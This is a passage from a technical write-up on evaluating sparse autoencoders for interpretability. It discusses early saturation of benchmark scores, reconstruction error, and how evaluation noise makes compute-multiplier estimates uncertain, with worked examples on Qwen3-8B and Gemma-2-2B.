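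The synthetic results mostly compare different designs, or a trained SAE with a perfect one. They don't show whether a given design's latents get closer to the true features as its MSE falls during longer training at the same width and L0. A compute multiplier for a trick that only speeds up training depends on that relationship. Much of the evidence also comes from Chanin and his co-authors, and SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction, which may not be true in real models.

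### Most of the score arrives early

Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents after training on 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many measures reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, and improved only slowly after that.

Karvonen and colleagues caution against concluding that the other 90 percent of the compute was wasted, because a small numerical gain may reflect a large qualitative one, and wider dictionaries may need more training. The saturation of sparse probing on synthetic data supports this caution, since a flat score there can hide real differences between dictionaries. In Chanin's runs of 1.5 billion tokens, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score also kept trending upwards for all four SAEs.

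Reconstruction has more room to improve over the same range. In Naihin and Stambler's experiments, stopping at 50 million tokens instead of 500 million left the reconstruction error about a fifth higher for both the ordinary and the cosine SAE. A method that halves the number of tokens may therefore barely lower a benchmark score while noticeably raising MSE.

### What a flat, noisy curve does to a multiplier

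Suppose the baseline's score rises by $g$ for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new method leads by $\Delta$ at equal compute. If the baseline keeps improving at that rate, the compute multiplier is

$$m = 10^{\Delta/g}$$

An error of $\epsilon$ in the score lead raises or lowers the compute multiplier by a factor of $10^{\epsilon/g}$, where $g$ is the score gained per tenfold increase in compute. On a flat curve $g$ is small, so even a small error can change the multiplier by a large factor.

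The next table uses the audit's thresholds for one-latent probing as $\epsilon$, but the other scores are invented. All three cases give the same multiplier.

| Test and curve | Baseline's gain per tenfold compute | New method's lead | Multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default probing, flat | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.06 to 178 |
| Default probing, steep | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 1.4 to 7.1 |
| sae-probes, flat | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 2.0 to 5.0 |

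The result in the top row could come from a method that wastes 94 percent of its compute or from one that saves more than 99 percent. That range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the baseline's curve were known. A rise of 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.035, so the baseline may not be improving at all, in which case the multiplier has no upper limit. By comparison, a 1 percent error in MSE on the GPT-4 curve changes the multiplier by about 20 percent.

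Averaging four evaluations of each SAE halves the evaluation noise, but reducing the noise from training requires more training runs, which can easily use up the compute the trick was supposed to save.

On Qwen3-8B, the gain from cosine scoring is well above the noise in the benchmark. Naihin and Stambler measured a lead of 0.141 to 0.146 in default one-latent probing, about four times the smallest reliable difference. The lead would still comfortably exceed that threshold if it were doubled to allow for a noisier SAE than the one in the audit. The scores also varied little between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.013. On Gemma-2-2B, the model in the audit, the lead was only 0.034, just below what a single evaluation of each SAE could establish. Naihin and Stambler report an error of 0.003 for this lead, so the difference between those two SAEs is probably real, but they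 describe it as a gap between fixed SAEs, and new training runs could change it.

The compute saving implied by the Qwen gain is much less certain. With BatchTopK, the cosine SAE scored 0.648 after 50 million tokens and the ordinary one scored 0.530. The ordinary one reached 0.667 after 500 million, a gain of 0.137 for ten times the tokens. The formula then gives a multiplier of 7.3, with a range of 4 to 13 from evaluation noise alone. With TopK, however, the ordinary SAE already scored 0.731 after 50 million tokens, and the cosine SAE led by only 0.071. If that baseline improved as fast as the BatchTopK one, the multiplier would drop to 3.3.
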